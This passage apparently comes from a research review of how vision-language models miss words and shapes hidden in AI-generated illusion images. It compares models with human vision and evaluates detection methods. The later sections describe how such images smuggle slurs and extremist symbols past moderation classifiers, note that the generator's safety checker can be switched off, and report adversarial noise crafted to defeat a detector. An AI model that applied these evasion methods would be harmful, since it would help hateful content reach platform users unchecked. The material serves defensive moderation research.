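| Scenes with dense texture: false alarm | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| Scenes shaped by stripes, grids and similar patterns: false alarm | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

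With this prompt and SMSP, the model reported something about as often in ordinary photographs as in pictures with a faint hidden shape. After zoom-out, it reported something three times as often in the photographs as in the pictures with a hidden shape. Neither method could therefore flag faint shapes in a mixed collection. Stronger patterns would presumably give better results.

ControlTrace separates the two groups much better, but its false alarms would still outnumber its correct detections if hidden shapes were rare. If one picture in 1,000 contained a hidden shape, then among 100,000 pictures ControlTrace would report content in about 62 of the 100 illusion images and about 5,300 of the ordinary ones. Only around 1% of its reports would be correct, so a person or another system would have to check them.

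### Unfamiliar generators and deliberate interference

A trained network may learn patterns specific to the generator that made its training pictures. Liu and colleagues tested ControlTrace, without retraining, on shapes hidden by other combinations of generator and control network.

| Generator and control network | Unprocessed (%) | SMSP (%) | ControlTrace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, QR Code Monster (used in training) | 10.2 | 37.6 | 63.8 |
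| SDXL, QR Code Monster | 13.8 | 38.1 | 43.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, QR Pattern | 13.8 | 25.9 | 38.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, QR Code | 10.2 | 30.1 | 27.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, QR Code | 5.2 | 22.6 | 4.8 |

In the last row, ControlTrace reached 4.78%, slightly below the score on the unprocessed pictures. At the highest conditioning strength, SMSP reached 38.0% and ControlTrace only 6.3%, so the pattern was not simply too faint. The generator was the same version of Stable Diffusion as in training, which suggests that the control network caused the low score. SMSP uses no training data and scored higher here. Training ControlTrace on several control networks might solve the problem, but the team did not try this.

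JPEG compression, random noise and resizing each changed ControlTrace's accuracy on faint shapes by at most two percentage points. Noise designed to mislead the network did far more damage. The team used access to the network and the true control image to calculate small pixel changes that made the network's drawings worse. Accuracy on the faint shapes fell from 43.3% to 20.3%, and to 9.0% when the changes could be twice as large.

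The same altered pictures hardly affected SMSP on clear words, and it still read 92.3% of them. But the noise targeted ControlTrace, so this does not show how well SMSP would handle noise that targeted SMSP. The team also did not check whether people could still read the altered pictures.

### Training the VLM itself

A VLM that could read the original picture would not need filtered copies or a second network. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 2,500 IlluChar images with LoRA, which adjusts a model through small added matrices. Accuracy on the remaining images rose from 11.6% to 22.9%, whereas SMSP raised it to 77.9% without training. The training did not carry over to other hidden content. The model named 33.5% of hidden animals before training and 31.5% after.

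Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ArmorOCR*, had more success by using processed pictures during training only. Their method starts with two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, a teacher and a student. The student sees the original picture. The teacher sees a resized, stretched, rotated, flipped or compressed version, whichever another VLM reads best, and its prompt also contains the correct text. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. For a token in the final answer, the loss is

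L = Σₖ p_T(k) · log( p_T(k) / p_S(k) )

where p_T(k) and p_S(k) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token k. The loss is zero when the two agree. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for locating text, transcribing it and answering questions about it.

Training raised the model's accuracy from 5.7% to 82.9% on pictures with text blended in by an AI generator. The best of the other models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 17.1%. The pictures come from AdvSpot, a benchmark made by the team that trained the model, and the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 35. On the "AI Illusions" in SmuggleBench, a larger benchmark of hidden text, the trained model reached 8.2%, up from zero.

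Each AdvSpot question identifies a region of the picture, and a longer answer counts as correct if it contains the right text. In SmuggleBench, the model has to extract the text from the whole picture without this guidance. The SmuggleBench illusions may also be harder or less like the training pictures. The 82.9% shows that a VLM can learn to read some blended text in a single look, but the 8.2% makes it doubtful that this skill extends to illusion images in general.

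### Models that process images with their own tools

Some VLMs can write and run code that edits a picture, then look at the result. In principle, they could read an illusion image as people do, by changing the view until the word appears. A VLM would have to be able to edit the picture and do so without being told to.

Describing a visual change in a prompt does not substitute for changing the image. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) tested how models name objects in photographs. The models received either a blurred photograph or a clear one with a description of a person whose eyesight would produce the same blur. Inside Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring removed much of the information about the object, while the description left it intact. The description changed the model's internal vectors in a direction almost perpendicular to the change from real blur (cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2). Telling a model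 to imagine squinting at an illusion image would presumably leave the image's distracting texture in place too.

Shrinking the image, which takes one line of code, may be enough to let a model read the hidden text. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* reports that the tested models missed almost all of the softly shaded texts at 512 by 512 pixels but read 93.7 to 100% of them at 64 by 64.

In the same study, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned an average of 1.09 texts per picture when asked simply to transcribe the text. When the prompt described both layers, the average rose to 1.99, but none of the model's answers for the shaded layer was fully correct. In most cases, the models' second text was unrelated to the real one. A model asked to find hidden text that it cannot see can therefore invent an answer.

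Benchmarks for image tools mostly concern other problems. The tools in *VTC-Bench* (2026) include rotating, flipping, cropping and zooming in. The prompt in *Beacon* (2026) invites the model to write Python code and suggests zooming in, rotating the picture or adjusting its contrast. These steps help with small or tilted lettering, but zooming in on an illusion image makes the hidden letters even larger relative to the view. A model with Python could also shrink or blur the picture, but it would have to try this without being told to.

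The closest result comes from VACoT, a model that Xu and colleagues trained to crop and resize pictures while answering. According to Cao and colleagues, it read 55% of AdvOCR, a set of 100 pictures with text that is hard for models to read. Qwen3-VL-8B read 21% without tools, and GPT-5 read 17%. AdvOCR covers several kinds of difficult text, so the score does not show how well VACoT reads illusion images. VACoT's training also encouraged it to edit pictures, so its score is only weak evidence of whether a general-purpose model would do so unprompted.

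*TIR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images with code, uses one version of its prompt that contains only the question and another that also suggests writing code to process the image. Comparing the results is a simple way to separate what a model can do from what it does without being told. To apply this comparison to illusion images, researchers would need to record every edit and add a third prompt that explicitly tells the model to shrink the picture. A model that read the hidden word only with the third prompt would be able to recover it, but only when told how. The test should also include ordinary pictures, because a model that always searches for hidden text may report words that are not there.

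## What does the gap show about model and human vision?

When a VLM finds no text in a picture but reads the word in a blurred copy, it can recognize and report the letters. Why it failed on the original is less clear. The vision encoder may fail to extract the word, or the model may have the information but not use it in its answer. It is also possible that the model's first pass over the picture is about as good as a person's first look, and that people do better only because they look again. Each explanation has some evidence, and people have some of the same difficulty.

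### Missing information or unused information?

Blurring adds nothing to a picture. A low-pass filter computes its output from the original pixels, so whatever a reader finds in the blurred copy was already in the original. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. If W is the hidden word, X the original picture and f(X) the filtered copy, then

I(W; f(X)) ≤ I(W; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If a model lacks the information, this must be because its encoder's vectors describe the word poorly, even though the pixels contain it.

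Because filtering the images helps models read the text, Tu and colleagues conclude that part of the weakness lies in how models perceive images, rather than in a lack of knowledge or capacity. The results are good evidence against a lack of knowledge, since a model that reads a character after filtering must have learned it. They are weaker evidence against a lack of capacity, because a filtered copy is easier to read and a model may be able to read it without being able to read the original.

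Research on texture and shape shows that a model does not always use the visual information it has. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested VLMs on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Changing the prompt shifted the answers towards shape or texture with little effect on accuracy. The encoder must have passed on both cues, since the prompt could bring out either one.

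Prompting helps models much less with hidden words. Asking them to imagine squinting didn't help much, and neither did naming the hidden word in the question. If the encoder had passed on a clear description of the letters, these prompts would probably have helped more.

The probes described earlier detected the presence of hidden text far better than they identified the characters. The model may therefore contain information that text is present but not use it when it answers "no text". Information about which letters are present seems to be mostly missing, although a probe that kept the arrangement of the patches might find more.

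### How people identify letters

People read using a fairly narrow band of spatial frequencies. The evidence comes from critical-band masking, which Harvey Fletcher developed to study hearing and Solomon and Pelli (1994) applied to reading in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*. The experimenter covers a letter with visual noise limited to a small range of frequencies, measures how much the noise interferes with recognition, and repeats this for other ranges. Noise interferes most at the frequencies the reader depends on and very little at others. Vision researchers call the filter that passes this band a channel.

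Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002), in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, summarise several such studies and put the most sensitive channel at one to three cycles per letter. Experiments with blurred text measure instead how much detail people need to read. Kwon and Legge (2012), in *Spatial-frequency requirements for reading revisited*, return to a 1985 study that measured reading speed at different levels of blur and put the requirement at about two cycles per letter. At that rate, a four-letter word that fills the width of a picture would need about 8 cycles per image, fewer than the 12 given by the three-cycle rule.

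The channel also shifts with the size of the letter. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* (1997) measured it for several typefaces and for Chinese characters, at sizes from 0.07 to 10 degrees of visual angle. Suppose that a straight line drawn through a character crosses n strokes on average, and that the character spans d degrees. Its line frequency is n/d. If people read large and small letters in the same way, the channel's frequency would rise in proportion to the line frequency. Instead, it followed

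f ∝ (n/d)^(2/3)

Multiplying both sides by d gives the number of cycles per letter:

f · d ∝ n^(2/3) · d^(1/3)

Readers rely on more cycles per letter, meaning finer detail relative to the letter's size, when a letter appears larger. If it appears ten times as large, they use about 2.2 times (10^(1/3)) as many cycles per letter.

This suggests a second benefit of stepping back from an illusion image. If a four-letter word fills a print 20 centimetres wide, each letter spans about 5.7 degrees from half a metre and 0.57 degrees from five metres. A reader who relies on three cycles per letter at the greater distance would rely on about 6.5 up close, which is 26 cycles per image instead of 12. A street scene has far more competing detail at 26 cycles. Stepping back would therefore remove the finest texture and also shift the reader's filter towards the coarse shape of the letters. The experiments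 used ordinary letters in noise, so applying the rule to letters made of coats and windows is an extrapolation.

### Do networks use the same frequencies?

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used critical-band masking to compare people with image classifiers. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted low-contrast grey photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and chair. The team added noise in one of seven frequency bands, each an octave (a doubling of frequency) wide. For each band, they found the noise level that reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results.

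The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, about the same as earlier studies had found for letters and striped patterns. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves, for ViT-B, to 5.98. The ViT-B result is the most relevant to VLMs because the model is a Vision Transformer.

Suppose each observer reads a hidden word at 12 cycles per image through a channel centred on that frequency, with the width that Subramanian and colleagues measured for objects.

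| Observer | Channel width (octaves) | Range around 12 cycles per image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 8.5 to 17 |
| ViT-B (narrowest network) | 2.30 | 5.4 to 27 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training (widest network) | 5.98 | 1.5 to 95 |

Texture at 25 cycles would fall outside the human channel but inside ViT-B's. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the channels VLMs use to read letters.

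A wide frequency channel would explain why texture interferes with reading, but it is different from a bias towards attending to high frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues describe the networks' channels as centred on low frequencies and extending beyond the human channel in both directions, so fine texture could disrupt a network that has no preference for it.

The narrow human channel may also make the word harder to notice. People were most sensitive to noise at roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image when they recognised objects, while the word in this example lies at 12. A viewer busy recognising the people in a street may be relying on frequencies more than an octave above the word. This would fit the common experience of missing the word at first and reading it easily a moment later.

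### People also miss the word at first

In Tu and colleagues' experiment, the fine background first drew participants' attention, much as it seems to draw a model's. Participants then squinted or moved back to adjust to the size of the characters.

People, like models, may take in information from an image that they don't report. In the hybrid-image experiments of 1994, viewers named the coarse scene after the briefest exposures but overlooked it when they had slightly longer to look. The visual system evidently takes in coarse structure very early, even if viewers then overlook it.

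Being able to look again explains only part of the difference between people and models, because people still score much higher after a brief look. With one second per image, participants in the IlluChar experiment read 60.0% of the images. The best of the six models, GLM-4.5V, read about 22% of all illusion images, averaging its scores on textures and scenes weighted by the number of images. People led it by nearly 78 percentage points with unlimited time and by about 38 with one second. By this rough measure, free viewing accounts for half of the gap.

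The estimate could be too high or too low. One second allows several eye movements and perhaps a quick squint, so the participants may have had more than a single look. The same ten people took both tests, so they had practice by the second and may have remembered any images that appeared twice. But they may also have made some errors because they didn't have time to read the longer strings.

The models' large gains with SMSP also suggest that a second look at a different scale helps a model at least as much as it helps a person. But SMSP's software chooses the scales in advance, whereas a person who notices a vague shape can move further back and check whether it becomes clearer.

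### Texture, shape and hidden shapes

Researchers had noticed a difference between human and machine vision well before VLMs became common. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and image classifiers pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. An observer's shape bias is the share of these pictures they classify by shape. People have a shape bias of 0.96 to 0.99, depending on the study, and even four-year-olds reach about 0.90. Most networks of that period scored between 0.1 and 0.4, so they would usually classify the cat as an elephant.

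Texture bias seems like a natural explanation for missed words, since a hidden word is a shape surrounded by texture. Subramanian and colleagues also found that networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias. Channel width alone explained 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks.

Newer models make this texture-bias explanation less convincing. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* found that VLMs lean towards shape by default. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to image classifiers' training made them rely less on texture and more on shape. Yet VLMs, which learn from both images and language, still miss the hidden words.

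The two kinds of pictures probably require different skills. In the picture of the cat, a clear outline separates the animal from its background, and a caption would mention the cat. In an illusion image, the viewer has to assemble the letter from separate objects. A model that relies on shape more than texture when both are present can still fail to assemble such a letter.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested this skill with three datasets, together called IllusionBench. They used Stable Diffusion and ControlNet to arrange scenes, such as a medieval village or a sand dune, into the shapes of letters, animals and other things. Hemmat reports in a summary that people were almost perfect, while the best models scored below 40% without worked examples.

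Lu, Thorat and colleagues later tested newer VLMs and a range of classifiers on 6,874 IllusionBench images, with 16 shapes in 11 kinds of scene (*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, 2025).

| Model | Hidden shape named (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8.71 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.47 |
| ResNet-50, trained on pictures with altered textures | 14.32 |
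| GPT-4o | 15.17 |
| ViT-L | 17.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.24 |
| ResNet-50, trained on a human-like visual diet | 36.21 |

The three VLMs (GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama) scored close to much smaller classifiers, even though they were prompted to look for a shape. Training on altered textures had given the network in the third row one of the strongest shape biases on the test by Geirhos and colleagues, yet it named only one hidden shape in seven, and its internal vectors still grouped the pictures by scene. A high shape bias therefore does not reliably predict whether a model can find a shape hidden in a scene.

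The network in the last row has the same basic design as the one in the first. Its training pictures started out blurred, faint and pale, as a newborn sees the world, and gradually became as clear as an adult's view. The test pictures were sharp and unfiltered. A network can therefore learn to recognise some hidden shapes in a single look, which supports the view that training causes part of the failure.

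Lu and colleagues made several versions of the network, and the one that recognized hidden shapes best lost some accuracy on ordinary pictures. A version that kept its accuracy on ordinary pictures named only 16.43% of the hidden shapes. This trade-off may be smaller in larger models, but the experiment gives no direct evidence either way.

Blur also helped less in training than its success as a filter would suggest. In a related set of networks, gradually reducing blur during training raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41. Gradually changing contrast sensitivity raised it to 0.73, and combining both with a third change raised it to 0.85. Unlike ordinary contrast adjustment, the contrast step removes the faintest waves from a picture, which mostly carry texture, and keeps the strong ones that define large objects.

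Models also have trouble with shapes that aren't hidden. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could match identical shapes shown in different orientations, colours, textures or surroundings. The models did much worse than people, especially on abstract shapes that fit no familiar category. They also did worse on simple flat textures, although they came close to people on materials in three-dimensional scenes. These results conflict with the simple idea that models see texture and people see shape. The models seem to do best when a picture contains something familiar to name, but letters are familiar too, so this alone cannot explain why models miss hidden text.

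### Unreadable text with no scene around it

Models can fail to read text that is in plain view. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on altered words and characters that people could still read, with no background scene.

For the Chinese test, the researchers took 100 four-character idioms, cut the characters horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined part of one to part of another. For the English test, they split 100 eight-letter words in half and overlaid the two halves. For *hardware*, a red *hard* and a green *ware* occupy the same space. Ten people took part, each reading their native script, and the study reports 100% accuracy on both tests.

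None of the nine models read more than 5.2% of the idioms completely. Claude Opus 4.1 reached that score with a prompt explaining that each character combined parts of two others. Qwen2-VL-7B got no idiom completely right, but its answers were on average 24.4% similar to the correct ones, equivalent to about one character in four. GPT-5 had the best result on the English words, at 20%. No model read *hardware* or *checksum*, but the models read *keyboard* in 55.6% of attempts, which would be 10 of 18 if each model tried it with two prompts.

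High-frequency attention bias cannot explain these failures, because there is no scene to distract the model and every edge belongs to a character. The reader has to decide which strokes belong together. In the English test, colour separates them. A filter that kept only the red parts would leave *hard* on its own, so the information is again present in the pixels, but blurring would not reveal it. No simple filter would restore the cut Chinese characters, which readers have to recognise from their parts. Zhang and colleagues argue that models lack expectations about how written symbols fit together. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model with such expectations.

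The study also has weaknesses that leave the exact size of the gap uncertain, though they are unlikely to account for scores near zero. One English prompt described the halves as "diagonally fused", although they lay on top of each other, and this may have misled the models. The paper gives no scores for the intact words and idioms, so the claim that models read clean text almost perfectly rests on other work. It also doesn't break down the human results, which makes it harder to judge a perfect score from ten people on 200 difficult items. The team states that AI tools did most of the coding and execution under human supervision.

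### How much of reading is guessing?

People who read the cut idioms could draw on their knowledge of the language, since two or three recognisable characters are often enough to identify an idiom. VLMs seem to do the same with hidden words. In the anagram test, Liu and colleagues generated 1,500 illusion images with real words and 1,500 with their anagrams, and accuracy was lower on the anagrams with every recovery method they tried.

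| Processing | Loss when an anagram replaced the word (points) |
|---|---|
| Zoom-out | 34.8 |
| ControlTrace | 31.8 |
| Seven views, most common answer | 24.3 |
| SMSP | 23.2 |

With the seven views, for instance, accuracy fell from 33.8% to 9.5%. The result for ControlTrace supports the idea that VLMs use their knowledge of spelling to complete partly legible words. ControlTrace's network learned only from icons, so any help from spelling must come from the VLM that reads the drawing. If the idea is right, a correct answer on a real word overstates how many letters the model detected.

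Part of the loss may come instead from the new arrangement of the letters. Two wide letters side by side may merge into one blob when the picture shrinks, while the same letters at opposite ends of a word stay separate. The scene also has to fit a different pattern. Testing the model on plain black-and-white pictures of the same words and anagrams would help separate these effects. If it lost 20 points on those too, most of the difference would have little to do with hiding the text.

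The study included no human readers, so it cannot show whether people depend on spelling to the same degree. They probably do to some extent, because people identify letters more accurately in words than in random strings. Existing tests with hidden strings give only indirect evidence. People misread almost a third of the short random strings in *Illusory VQA*, but they read all of the smallest text in IlluChar, including digit strings such as 24681357, where knowledge of spelling is no help. People can evidently read a hidden string one character at a time when it is clear. How much they guess when the letters are faint is still unknown.

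## Can hidden text carry hateful messages past automated moderation?

Hidden text that people can read but AI models miss helps anyone trying to get a message past moderation software. Many platforms screen uploaded pictures automatically. If the software detects only a street scene, a slur or extremist symbol hidden in it can reach viewers who know how to look. A caption can tell them to squint or step back. The person posting can also check each picture by eye and discard any in which the message is hard to read.

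### Misuse since 2023

*For the Lulz?* (Cauberghs, 2023), published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, describes illusion images on the anonymous message board 4chan that hid antisemitic caricatures, Nazi symbols, portraits of Nazi leaders and racist slogans. Users began making them in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and some posted instructions and urged others to join in. In one picture, explosions over a bombed city formed a Star of David. Cauberghs compares the images to an inside joke that works once the viewer notices it, and worries that the humour makes extremist ideas acceptable to people who would reject them if they were stated plainly. Cauberghs does not test whether it does.

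The practice soon spread beyond 4chan. *Propaganda for Fun*, by the ADL, a US organisation that monitors antisemitism, shows a Nazi death's head hidden in a winter cabin scene on the messaging app Telegram. It also shows a neo-Nazi sun wheel hidden in a picture of women in a field on the social network Gab. *Generative Hate*, a briefing by Australia's Online Hate Prevention Institute (OHPI), links such pictures to the fashion for hidden words in late 2023. Many models can read a hidden word in a blurred or shrunken copy, so OHPI's claim that AI can produce these images but cannot decode them is too strong in general, though it fits models that receive only the original.

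These accounts show that people made and shared hateful illusion images, but they include no counts and no tests of whether any filter missed one. *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024) reports that moderation on 4chan and Telegram focuses mainly on child sexual abuse material, while hate speech often stays up. Either site may therefore have had no filter that would have removed a hateful symbol even if it had not been hidden.

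### The Hateful Illusion dataset

To test moderation tools, Qu and colleagues used a language model to list common slurs and extremist symbols, added phrases from an earlier study, and collected two or three pictures of each symbol. They then gave GPT-4o each message as a plain picture and dropped those it did not classify as hateful or sensitive. This left 62 messages, made up of 23 slurs and phrases and 39 pictures of 18 symbols. They hid each message in 30 scenes, producing 1,860 images.

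The three annotators then judged every original picture. In a second round, they judged blurred or shrunken copies of the pictures where they had found nothing. A majority vote decided each judgment.

| Hidden message | Images | Found in the original | Found only in the second round | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and phrases | 690 | 248 | 356 | 86 |
| Symbols | 1,170 | 783 | 184 | 203 |
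| Total | 1,860 | 1,031 | 540 | 289 |

The 1,571 images in which annotators found the message (84.5%) make up the Hateful Illusion dataset. To measure agreement, the team used Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed rate of agreement between annotators and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.860 for words and 0.725 for symbols, so the annotators mostly saw the same things.

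The annotators noticed the message straight away in about two-thirds of the dataset's images. Although they knew what to look for, many of these images would hide the message poorly from a human reviewer. Symbols were easier to spot than words, perhaps partly because the team used a higher conditioning strength for symbols.

The team switched off Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker while generating the images. With the checker on, it blocked only 3.0% of them, or about 56 of 1,860. Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can also switch the checker off.

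### Classifiers also miss messages in plain view

Qu and colleagues gave the 1,571 images to six moderation classifiers, programs that label a picture as safe or unsafe. Four are commercial: OpenAI's Omni, Google's SafeSearch and two Microsoft services. The other two are Stable Diffusion's safety checker and Q16, an open-source classifier that researchers have used to find unsafe pictures in large training datasets.

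The team also ran two comparisons that help explain the results. In one, the classifiers received the 62 messages as plain pictures, with no scene around them. In the other, they received illusion images that hid harmless digits. The table gives the share of pictures each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Open words (%) | Open symbols (%) | Hidden words (%) | Hidden symbols (%) | Hidden digits, harmless (%) |
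|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Omni | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0.0 | 15.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Microsoft Image Moderation | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Microsoft Multimodal Moderation | 21.7 | 43.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 65.2 | 23.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Q16 | 69.6 | 84.6 | 20.9 | 24.5 | 17 |

No classifier flagged more than a quarter of the hateful illusion images. But the first three flagged at most one of the 23 words even when the words weren't hidden, so their failure on the hidden words is almost no evidence that the camouflage worked. The low rates may be partly because Omni, Q16 and the safety checker had no separate category for hate. The team counted any "unsafe" verdict from them instead.

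The stronger classifiers flag far fewer symbols when the symbols are camouflaged. Microsoft's multimodal service flagged 17 of the 39 symbols shown openly but only 0.2% of the images that hid them. Q16 flagged 33 of the 39 open symbols but about a quarter of the hidden ones.

Even Q16's score probably overstates how many messages it detects, since it also flagged 17% of the harmless digit images. It may often respond to something in the scene rather than to the hidden message. If the digit test used the 260 digit images described elsewhere in the study, the four-point difference between hidden words and digits could be chance. The 7.5-point difference between symbols and digits is harder to attribute to chance.

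A platform can catch openly written slurs in a picture without an image classifier that detects hateful content. It can extract the text and compare it with a list of banned words. Hidden words also get past this check if the text-extraction software misses them.

### VLMs as moderators

VLMs did much better on the open messages. Qu and colleagues asked nine VLMs three yes-or-no questions about hateful or offensive content, two of which mentioned hidden patterns. Another prompt described steps, including blurring and shrinking the picture, before asking for a verdict, but the models received only the original picture. For hidden messages, the table gives either the average score on the three questions or the score with the step-by-step prompt, whichever is higher.

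| Model | Open words (%) | Open symbols (%) | Hidden words (%) | Hidden symbols (%) | Hidden digits, harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82.6 | 53.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 87.0 | 89.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0 | 89.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.1 | 59.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Next | 8.7 | 43.6 | 10.2 | 9.0 | 9 |
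| Qwen-VL | 73.9 | 82.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| CogVLM | 34.8 | 79.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| CogVLM-2 | 39.1 | 17.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | not reported |

GPT-4o helped select the unhidden messages, so its perfect score on them isn't independent evidence that it can detect hateful text. Gemini 2, which didn't help select them, flagged 87% of unhidden words and 3% of hidden ones, so camouflage explains most of its failures on hidden words.

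LLaVA-Next had the highest score on hidden messages, 10.2%, but this is weak evidence that it detected them. It also flagged 9% of the harmless images, and it flagged hidden words slightly more often than words shown openly. Qu and colleagues do not specify which prompt they used for the harmless images, so the 10.2% and 9% rates may not be directly comparable. The step-by-step prompt that produced LLaVA-Next's best result lowered GPT-4o's score on hidden words from 2.3% to 0.4%.

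The models could also have detected the symbols without recognising them as hateful. To check this, the team asked open questions about what the pictures contained and included 260 images with hidden digits. No model identified more than 9.5% of the digits. Recognising a digit requires no knowledge of extremist symbols, so the main obstacle seems to be finding the hidden pattern.

Blurring the images and then applying histogram equalization raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. But Qu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for filtered images, and the detection rate would also rise if the filter made every image look suspicious, including harmless ones.

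### Adaptive View Retrieval

Chen and Soydaner addressed both requirements in July 2026 with Adaptive View Retrieval, a system that compares each upload with a library of known messages. It uses the same seven processed versions, or views, as their HC-Bench test, but combines them into one decision instead of counting any correct answer as a success.

1. Software makes the seven views of the uploaded picture and of every plain picture in the library.
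2. CLIP, which stays unchanged, turns each view into a vector. Small trained networks then adjust the vectors for comparison.
3. Another trained component, the gate, assigns each view a weight between 0 and 1. The seven weights add up to 1 and differ from one upload to the next.
4. The system scores the upload against each library picture and selects the best match.
5. A separate network decides whether the upload is harmful or harmless.

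If zₖ(x) is the adjusted vector for view k of upload x, and zₖ(mⱼ) is the vector for the same view of library picture mⱼ, the matching score is

Sⱼ(x) = τ · Σₖ αₖ(x) · cos( zₖ(x), zₖ(mⱼ) )

where αₖ(x) is the weight that the gate assigns to view k and τ is a learned scaling constant. For hidden words, the gate gave most of the weight to the blurred view. For clearly visible symbols, it also relied on the views that separate a foreground from a background, and it shifted towards the blurred view when the symbols were faint.

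The test mixed hateful illusion images with harmless ones that hid digits. Chen and Soydaner report balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (share of hateful images flagged + share of harmless images passed)

In a test set of 1,170 images, Adaptive View Retrieval flagged 95.9% of the hateful images and passed 90.6% of the harmless ones, missing 41 hateful images and raising 17 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 50% for a system that flags everything or nothing. Most of the hateful images it missed contained hidden symbols, especially faint ones. In one case, the system matched a faint hate symbol to a digit and passed the image as harmless.

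Simple filters without training reached at most about 60% on the same test. Some exposed more hateful messages but also raised more false alarms, which suggests that the high detection rates after blurring may also come with more false alarms.

Most of the improvement comes from training and from using several views. A version trained on the original picture alone reached 79.5%, and seven views with equal weights reached 89.1%. Learned weights added another 4.1 points, slightly more than the standard deviation of 3.1 points across random seeds.

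It is unclear why the test set has 1,170 images. Chen and Soydaner reserved 15% of the data for testing, which would be only about 275 of the 1,571 hateful images and 260 digit images. They repeated each experiment three times, so the total may include images counted in more than one run. The reported rates imply that about 180 of the 1,170 images were harmless, and the number of different harmless images may be much smaller.

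All the harmless pictures in the test hid digits, so the system could do well by learning that digits are harmless and any other hidden shape is hateful. Testing it on pictures that hide names, hearts or company logos would show whether it had learned more than that. The test also included no ordinary photographs, which make up far more of a platform's uploads than illusion images do.

The system also cannot identify a message that is missing from its library, though a library suits a platform that already keeps lists of slurs and extremist symbols. Chen and Soydaner report that performance dropped when they tested whole families of symbols that were not in the training data, but they give no figure.

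They also argue that moderators could add a new symbol to the library without retraining the system. The system could then suggest the new symbol as a match, but the addition would not directly change the harmful-or-harmless decision, because the network in step 5 does not use the match. A reviewer could also see the closest library picture and the weight of each view, but neither would fully explain why the system flagged the upload.

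The system works very well when the list of possible answers is short and complete. When Chen and Soydaner also retrained CLIP, the system correctly named 96.0% of the digits, 85.5% of the clothes and 97.6% of the animals in the pictures from *Illusory VQA*. That is close to the human score on digits and above it on clothes and animals. But the system had only ten classes to choose from in each test, and a platform has no complete list of what its users might hide.

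### False alarms on a large platform

ControlTrace is a network that redraws hidden patterns for a VLM to read. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the VLM named the correct object in 36.3% of faint illusion images and reported a hidden object in 5.28% of ordinary photographs. At those rates, false alarms would far outnumber correct results even if one picture in 1,000 hid a shape, and illusion images may be rarer than that on a large platform.

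Suppose that a platform receives a million uploads and 100 of them are illusion images. The other 999,900 are ordinary photographs.

- Correctly named: 100 × 0.363 ≈ 36
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.0528 ≈ 52,800

Moderators would therefore face more than 1,400 false alarms for every correct result. At 30 seconds per picture, checking the false alarms would take 440 hours. If π is the share of illusion images, r the rate of correct results and f the false-alarm rate, correct results make up

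πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

of the two groups combined, or about 0.07% here. For the groups to be equal in size, the system could raise only about one false alarm per 27,500 photographs.

The share of illusion images is an assumption, not an estimate from any platform. The measured rates also come from conditions that differ from real moderation:

- The illusion images hid neutral objects at the weakest conditioning strength. Clearer patterns would probably be easier to detect.
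- The prompt asserted that the picture contained a hidden animal or object, although it allowed the answer "none". A more neutral prompt might cause fewer false alarms, but it might also miss more hidden objects.
- Real uploads include memes, screenshots and drawings as well as photographs, and could produce a different false-alarm rate.

Liu and colleagues caution that their results do not establish how often an alarm would be correct on a real platform.

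A second check could reduce the workload. Most false alarms would presumably name an ordinary animal or object, since the prompt asked for one. Software could compare the answers with a list of hateful words and symbols and discard any that didn't match. If one false alarm in 1,000 (a hypothetical ratio) resembled an entry on the list, about 53 would remain. However, the check would also discard a hateful symbol if the VLM described it as something harmless.

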